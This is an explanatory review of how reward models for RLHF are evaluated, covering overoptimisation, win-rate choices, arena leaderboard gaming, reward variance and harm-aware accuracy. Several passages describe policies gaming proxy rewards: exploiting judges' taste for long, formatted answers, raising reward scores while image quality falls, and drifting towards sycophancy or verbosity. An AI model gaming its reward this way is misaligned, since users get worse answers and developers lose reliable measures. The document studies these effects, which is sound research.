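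In the experiments, the peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples instead of training policies. Still, their result implies that two developers with the same policy but different amounts of preference data should stop optimising at different points.

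If overoptimisation comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, labelling such responses and retraining on them should reduce it. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold model instead of people to label preferences. In each round they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease, and combining the data from all rounds worked best. But for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

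The finding that policy size hardly matters looks less secure. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies of three sizes without the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters coincided with severe overoptimisation at 2.8 billion. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard safe KL divergence and has to check the policy's outputs.

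### How testers produce a win rate

A win rate depends on several choices, starting with the baseline. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) compared reward models by the quality of their best-of-64 choices, using a response from the starting policy as the baseline. One reward model achieved a win rate of 85.2% and another 90.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 5.2-point difference implies that the second model's choices would beat the first's 62% of the time. A weak baseline compresses differences between good systems, so it is worth also comparing the best policies directly, as Pace and colleagues did.

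Win rates also depend on the prompts. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that win rates on Chatbot Arena vary widely between subsets of the data, such as different languages. A policy can move up or down the rankings simply because the mix of prompts has changed.

The tester also needs a judge, either people or a language model. Model judges can favour whichever response comes first, so Pace and colleagues randomised the order. In their direct comparisons between policies, they declared a draw if reversing the order changed GPT-4's verdict.

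Testers also have to decide how to count ties. If a policy has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, its win rate is 57% if ties are dropped, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 40% if only outright wins count. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive result as two wins or two losses, which also gives 55% in this example.

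Human and model judges both tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and a policy can learn to exploit this. But length is a poor guide to correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a dummy reward model based on verbosity on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. It picked the correct one only 46% of the time, and 31% of the time on programming tasks.

One way to correct for length is to add it to the Bradley–Terry model:

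$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s + \gamma\,\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $\gamma$ is the judges' estimated preference for length, and $\sigma(s)$ is the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. If a policy wins 60% of comparisons and its extra length contributes 0.3 to the exponent, the corrected win rate is about 53%. Style control extends the same idea to features such as headings and lists. The correction can go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user wanted.

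### When the judge resembles the reward model

If a tester trains a policy to score highly on a reward model and then uses that reward model, or one very like it, to judge the results, the win rate will be high whether or not the responses are good. Pace and colleagues criticise earlier work for judging policies with the reward models used to optimise them, and their own evaluation shows one way to avoid this.

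Their method creates extra training data for a reward model by scoring 64 responses to a prompt with an existing preference model and pairing the best with the worst. To judge the results, the team trained a separate model, the Autorater, on human preferences from the test set, and used GPT-4 as a second judge. They also tested a rival method that relies on a language model's labels, using PaLM 2 for these so that GPT-4 would not judge a system trained on its own labels.

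On summaries of Reddit posts, held-out accuracy and the Autorater's verdicts did not always agree:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on held-out human preferences | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labelled pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best responses paired with random ones | 69.5% | 87.0% |
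| The same, plus best responses paired with worst ones | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The third reward model had the lowest accuracy but the second-highest win rate. Repeating the best-and-worst procedure similarly reduced the gain in accuracy but improved the responses chosen by best-of-N sampling. Pace and colleagues argue that the human comparisons involve responses the policy would rarely write, so accuracy on them partly measures an ability the reward model won't need.

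The Autorater judge was trained on the same dataset as the reward models and came from the same T5 family, so it may have shared some of their errors. GPT-4 also rated the rival method highly, and the team acknowledged that this could reflect a bias towards labels from language models. Human judges would remove this particular problem, but they cost more.

### Cost and dependence on the set-up

The most common objection to downstream testing is that it is expensive. Supporters mostly concede this, but reply that best-of-N sampling captures much of the effect without any training. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect reliability and proposes an alternative based on best-of-N curves, which show how the quality of the chosen response changes as $N$ grows. Frick and colleagues drew such curves for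 up to 32 responses per problem, using tasks with checkable answers. On a programming benchmark, many of the reward models showed overoptimisation even within that range.

Best-of-N sampling is a decent compromise, but it can only choose among responses that the initial policy already writes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, although gold and proxy scores were related in a similar way under both methods. So a reward model that performs well under best-of-32 sampling could still fail in a long training run.

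Another objection is that the result depends on the base model, the algorithm and its settings. Changing only the amount of optimisation can reverse a comparison. For example, two reward models might follow the best-of-N curve above, one with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ and the other with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The first gives the larger gain with 16 samples (0.99 against 0.90), but the second does with 1,000 samples (1.35 against 1.25).

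Supporters can answer that this dependence on the policy and algorithm is a fact about reward models, not a fault in the test. A developer who has already chosen both wants to know which reward model works with them. The argument is persuasive for that developer, but it is little help to someone publishing a reward model for others, who can't test every combination.

A model can also get worse in ways that a single win rate doesn't show. *CriticHack* (2026) reports cases in robot training where the overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. Similarly, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that too much training can make a language model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking. Testers can reduce this risk by reporting results separately for different kinds of task and failure, but only for failures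 they think of in advance.

### Can public arenas be trusted?

Public arenas collect human judgments on a scale that few developers could afford, but they have drawn serious criticism. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the preferred one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

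Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to inflate the highest score. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

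Arena's better argument is that the inflation, which it estimated at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also objected that the gains of 50 to 100 points in Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, but a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough new votes. This deals with companies choosing a version that scored well by chance, but not with companies choosing the version that best suits the arena's visitors.

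Singh and colleagues also found that access to arena data could help a company train a model specifically to score well on the arena. Raising the share of arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so human votes may not show a gain of the same size.

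Rankings can be fragile even if everyone behaves well. Huang and colleagues showed that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more robust.

Deliberate manipulation is a bigger threat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated from an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could alter the ranking, and its researchers worked with the arena's developers on defences that make this more expensive. But in November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues reported that single strategies could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places in public arena data, and combined strategies by up to 45. They consider any arena vulnerable if it uses the Bradley–Terry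 model and lets outsiders freely choose prompts, cast votes or submit models.

Much of this criticism applies to company leaderboards more than to controlled tests of reward models. In Frick and colleagues' arena experiment, the policies competed only with one another and three unmodified models, and the site assigned users at random. The team published every policy's score, so nobody could enter 27 versions and keep only the best. The votes still reflected the tastes of the people who happened to visit the site that week.

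## The case for testing a reward model together with its policy

A common complaint about downstream tests is that a win rate depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues treat this dependence as the main fact to explain. If a reward model can train one policy well and another badly, no score for the reward model alone can show how good it is, whether that score is accuracy on a fixed benchmark or a win rate obtained with a different policy. They conclude that testers should evaluate the reward model and the policy together.

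*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, examines which of a reward model's mistakes matter for a given policy. The two papers share four authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Reward variance

The central quantity is *reward variance*, which measures how far a reward model's scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

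$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V\big)^2\Big], \qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

where $V$ is the average score of the policy's responses. The same number is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy.

Suppose people rank four responses A>B>C>D, and two reward models score them as follows:

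| Response | How often the policy writes it | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| B | 50% | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| C | 30% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| D | Almost never | −0.9 | −0.90 |

Both models order all six pairs correctly, and their scores cover the same range. But the reward variance is 0.176 under model 1 and 0.00005 under model 2, 3,600 times smaller. Model 2 uses nearly its whole range to separate D from the rest, and this policy doesn't write D. Model 2 would have a high reward variance for a policy that often wrote D.

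### Why low variance slows training

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are *policy gradient* methods. They change the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises the average score fastest. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. The logit of response $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

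The bracket is the response's *advantage*, which is how far its score exceeds the policy's average. In the example, the logit of A, the best response, initially rises 60 times faster under model 1 (at a rate of 0.132) than under model 2 (0.0022). When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and small changes to the policy barely affect its average score. Razin and colleagues call this a flat objective landscape.

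A weak push at the start wouldn't matter much if it strengthened quickly. The team proved that it can't, because low variance also limits how fast the gradient grows. If $t_\gamma$ is the training time needed to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$, then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts, using the policy before training. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold, and the 3,600-fold difference in the example raises it about 15-fold.

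$C$ depends on the desired improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. It is tiny for real language models, since the length alone contributes a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, or about one in two million for responses of up to 512 tokens. The theorem therefore can't predict how long a real training run will take, but it shows that low variance is an obstacle however accurate the reward model is.

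*MMR1* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, contains a complementary theorem. For a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement in the reward model's score has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The MMR1 team used this result to choose training prompts, but high variance does not guarantee improvement by any other measure.

### Accurate but slow

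Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards and variance depends on the distances between them, so a reward model can have high accuracy and low variance, or the reverse. Razin and colleagues proved that for any initial policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the policy improve arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one that makes it improve quickly.

The perfectly accurate model resembles model 2, but its scores for likely responses are even closer together. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and all the others low scores that rank them in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. It still works because training quickly concentrates the policy on the favoured response. This takes time at most proportional to one over that response's initial probability, so the policy must already produce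 it occasionally.

This result proves only that such a case exists, and nobody would deliberately build the inaccurate model. Razin and colleagues add that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training a policy. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

Their third theorem concerns the choice of policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, one in prose and one in bullet points. One reward model gives a high score only to the prose answer, and another only to the bulleted one. A policy that often writes the prose answer and almost never the bulleted one will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendencies. The proof uses policies of equal initial quality, so the difference doesn't come from one of them starting out better.

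The case for testing a reward model together with its policy does not apply to best-of-N sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method, because only the order of the candidates matters. They leave open what role accuracy plays in methods such as DPO.

### Scores need a common scale

Doubling every score quadruples the reward variance without changing how the reward model ranks responses, so comparing variance across models makes sense only after normalising their scores. Razin and colleagues took 500 prompts, sampled 10 responses to each from the initial policy, and had each reward model score all 5,000. They then normalised each model's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

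The normalised scores have a total variance of 1, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that roughly 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, where differences in score are arbitrary under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model can therefore have a low reward variance on this scale partly because its scores differ a lot between prompts.

### The 2025 experiments

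Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, instead of from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth model by dividing ArmoRM's own scores by a thousand on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but made the scores of different responses to the same prompt nearly equal on that half.

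| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

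The policy was trained with each reward model using RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. Policies trained with accurate models tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the initial policy. Reward variance therefore matters most when training is short, as it usually is in RLHF.

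After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's responses was −0.28. But these figures rest on only six reward models, and the artificial one does much to make accuracy look bad. The team's further experiments, all with Pythia-1B, gave weaker results:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy averaged |
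|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Policy first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Different model as the true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Reward variance alone is a mediocre predictor in four of the five experiments. Averaging it with accuracy (measured on both kinds of response) works well in four of the five. In the experiment where the average did not work well, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance did little to distinguish them.

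A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six policies. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters and the largest policies about 3 billion. This table gives the gain in true reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading:

| Policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
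| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the theory predicts. However, the model with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six policies, though its lead on one of those four was within the noise. A developer who chose by RewardBench alone would have lost 16% of the possible gain on Pythia-1B and 13% on Llama-3.2-1B.

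RM-Gemma-2B combined high reward variance with low accuracy. Its variance was the highest for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, yet it produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies. Something other than variance and accuracy must explain the results for Pythia-1B. GRM-Llama had a higher reward variance than GRM-Gemma and was at least as accurate on both kinds of response, but it trained the policy less well. When the team repeated the experiment with GRPO, the gap widened to 0.067 for GRM-Llama against 0.131 for GRM-Gemma.

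### Can the training algorithm fix low variance?

GRPO usually stretches scores that are too close together by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, which both become about {−1.22, 0, 1.22} after the division. In the four-response example above, the two reward models would give the policy almost the same training signal under GRPO, because each spaces A, B and C evenly.

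But stretching the scores also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves that under this normalisation the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to its reward variance, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a minimum a hundred times higher, other things being equal. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both win rates and the diversity of responses when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

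With image generators, the outcome can be worse than slow learning. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that widely used image reward models give almost the same score to different images from one prompt. Dividing score differences by this small spread turns trivial differences into large updates, and the reward model's score keeps rising while the images get worse.

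Razin and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that multiplying the scores by a constant did not change their results. So normalisation changes the likely symptom of the problem without removing it. Under GRPO, low variance is more likely to make training noisy or misdirected than slow.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance measures the spread of a reward model's scores, not their accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses how probability shifts among outputs during policy gradient training and classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on the true reward.

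If a reward model scores a bad response above the best one, training leads the policy to the bad response, which is the overoptimisation described earlier. A bad response can also do harm if its score is above the policy's average but below the best response's. If the policy already writes that response often, training may get stuck there. Best-of-N sampling wouldn't have this second problem, because the reward model still ranks the best response first.

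Reward model errors are usually harmless when a response scores below the policy's average, because the response's own score lowers its probability whether that score is slightly or badly wrong. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the reward model gives two poor responses 0.1 and 0.3 in the wrong order, training makes both less likely. The error does matter if the response is actually the best available, because the policy then becomes less likely to produce it.

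Errors on responses the policy almost never writes are also benign, because a response's influence on training is proportional to its probability. The team proved that such errors barely change the trained policy if the initial probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. If the reward model overrates a quirk that appears in one response in 1,000, the quirk may be harmless in a short run but dominate the policy's responses after a long one.

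**Beneficial errors.** A reward model can help by underrating a mediocre response. One of the team's simulations had a best response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and three bad ones with −1 each. The initial policy produced the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and the bad ones 45%, so its average true reward was 0.

With correct scores, the best response's logit initially rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and the mediocre one's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best one's probability falls. The mediocre response stops gaining as the policy's average score approaches 0.8, but by then the policy rarely writes the best response and gets few chances to learn from it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, the average starts at −0.9. The best response's logit then rises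 at 0.095 while all the others fall, so the policy converges on the best response without first favoring the mediocre one.

The theorem behind this example is that the delay from correct scoring can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If its initial probability is $p$, the time needed is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the error. The exponents are close, so the guaranteed advantage grows slowly in relative terms as $p$ falls. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million.

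The example also shows that reward variance measured at the start of training can mislead. It is 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the helpful error, so a tester who relied on it would pick the correct scores, even though training with them is slower. They slow training later, when the policy settles on the mediocre response and the variance collapses.

Whether an error helps also depends on how the network represents the responses. The calculation above assumes that what the policy learns about one response doesn't carry over to another. If the mediocre and best responses are very similar, the policy may need to be rewarded for the mediocre one to reach the best one.

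The team tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding two checkable instructions to each prompt, such as a requirement to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In such cases, the all-or-nothing reward taught the policy both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work.

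### Harm-aware accuracy

The team used this classification to modify ranking accuracy. Each test item has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses. Ordinary accuracy counts an item as correct if $y^+$ has the highest score. *Harm-aware accuracy* also accepts it if every rejected response scores below the policy's average:

$$\text{HAcc} = \text{share of items with } \max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\}$$

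Here $\bar V(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, which the team estimated from 10 sampled responses. In the earlier example, where the average is 0.5, scoring the preferred response 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3 is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version. If the rejected response scored 0.7, it would be an error under both measures.

To compare the two measures, the team trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. For each measure, the table gives its rank correlation with the gain in true reward, and the share of the largest possible gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest score.

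| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy is clearly better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly identical. A likely reason is that Qwen3-1.7B-Base has not been trained to follow instructions, so its average score is low and few rejected responses fall below it. For OLMo, harm-aware accuracy leads to a worse choice.

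Even the best correlations are weak. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. This may be partly because many of the reward models worked about equally well. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, nine of the 13 gains were between 0.268 and 0.290, so small random differences could reorder them.

The reward model internlm2-1.8b is the best evidence in these experiments that the policy matters. It ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly and was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo. But when it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the resulting model won only 0.9% of comparisons against the untrained version, as judged by a GPT model. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, since internlm2-1.8b scored 85.0% for this policy, the same as a reward model that trained it successfully.

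The measure's design has two weaknesses. It can fail to penalize a reward model for scoring an excellent response below average, which is harmful if that response is the best available. A reward model can also get a perfect score by rating all the test responses below the policy's own. The team tried giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help.

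The choice of prompts mattered more. The correlations were negative when the team calculated both measures on RewardBench 2 prompts instead of the training prompts. Others have also found benchmark accuracy to be an unreliable guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls RewardBench useful but not always predictive of RLHF quality, and Malik and colleagues found that it matters whether the policy and reward model descend from the same base model.

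### How far the argument goes

The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The theorems showing that accurate reward models can train a policy slowly, and that different policies need different reward models, also assume that each response has its own logit. Real language models share parameters between responses, so learning from one response changes many others. The analysis of errors assumes a single prompt and a simplified linear policy. The experiments suggest that the effects also occur in real language models, though only in fairly small ones. They use reward models to represent human preferences, or a GPT model to judge win rates, rather than human judges.

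Testing a reward model together with its policy requires samples from that policy. Generating ten responses per prompt takes much less compute than a training run, and a tester can reuse the responses for every candidate reward model. But these responses come from the policy as it was before training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a toy experiment in which the reward model was accurate on the initial policy's samples but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. A careful tester would therefore repeat the measurements during training.

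Which reward model looks better can also depend on how long the policy is trained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models that reason in words before judging responses. The policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, the policy trained with a judge without that special training had a rating of 542.

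Developers still need human rankings, because people's judgements are the only evidence about which responses are better. Reward variance is cheap to measure because it requires no labels, but it can't show whether the scores favour good responses or bad ones. Harm-aware accuracy uses the same human rankings as ordinary accuracy and only changes which mistakes count.

Testing a reward model together with its policy changes which rankings are worth collecting. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on verified outputs from the policy made it better at choosing image captions, even though its benchmark accuracy fell. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best of the developer's own policy samples. This requires new labels whenever the policy changes substantially, so it loses much of the savings that make a fixed ranking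 test attractive.

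## Does agreement with rankings predict downstream results?

If ranking accuracy predicts how good a policy will be, developers can skip most of their training runs. To test whether it does, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, use each one to train a policy or choose among responses, and calculate the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result. The correlations range from below zero to 0.87. In general, accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well. It predicts the results of training less reliably, and perhaps not at all among decent reward models.

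### The cost of an inaccurate reward model

These experiments need a measure of how much quality a developer loses by optimising the reward model instead of the true preference. Gleave and colleagues defined policy regret by comparing the best possible policies for the two rewards, but nobody can find the best possible language model. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore adapted the definition to RLHF. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's responses, and consider only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the initial one. The regret is then

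$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values that those policies can reach. Regret is 0 for the best of them and 1 for the worst.

The two extremes are still unknown in practice, so the team used an estimate. They trained one policy $\pi$ on the reward model and another, $\pi^*$, on the true reward with the same settings, then compared their gains over the initial policy $\pi_0$:

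$$\text{share of the gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the initial policy has an average true reward of 2. Training on the true reward raises it to 6, and training on the reward model raises it to 5. The reward model has kept three quarters of the possible gain and lost a quarter. (The team calls this number the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value means a smaller loss.)

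Like Gao and colleagues, the team used reward models in place of human judges. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. The flips overlapped, so data sets with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped, for example, would disagree on 10%. The team used each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, which they optimised with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO.

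| Relationship between accuracy and the gain kept | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row describes a developer who always picks the most accurate reward model. The developer scores 1 if the resulting policy is the best of the nine, 1/2 if it is second best, and so on. Picking at random would average 0.31, so accuracy is clearly useful, but it often fails to identify the best reward model. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes produced policies with quite different regret.

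The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent results would. The PPO result also looks unstable. With no KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment but only 0.48 in a follow-up experiment on the penalty, which used the same reward models. In the follow-up, a penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40, which suggests that the penalty made the overall order easier to predict but the winner harder to identify.

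Flipping labels at random probably also makes accuracy look like a better predictor of downstream results than it is in practice. Real reward models tend to have systematic faults, such as scoring long answers too highly, and two models with the same accuracy can have different faults.

### Best-of-N sampling across 113 reward models

The largest experiment used RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues designed partly to predict downstream results. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct one highest. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The team checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty common tests of language models, since shared prompts could make the benchmark look more predictive than it is.

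Five of the six subsets work this way and cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

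Ties tests the distances between scores as well as their order. For example, suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "grey" 0.3. It does well on both counts, because the gap between green and grey (1.3) is much larger than the gap between red and green (0.4). If it gave green 0.5 instead, the order would still be right, but the gap between red and green (1.5) would be far larger than the gap between green and grey (0.2). A policy trained with it might learn mainly to say "red".

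Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They scored the chosen responses on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test score of the responses it chose. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but the team trained many of them from the same few base models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

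This is good evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results, but two features of the experiment made a correlation easier to find. The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, and the team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 responses right that the reward model's choice mattered less. Accuracy should therefore be less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

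The result also concerns correctness more than human taste. Six of the seven tests have checkable answers, and the seventh uses a language model as judge. The RewardBench 2 labels similarly come mostly from verification programs, language models and manual checks of correctness.

### PPO with 17 reward models

The same team then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The initial policy scored 54.1.

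| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

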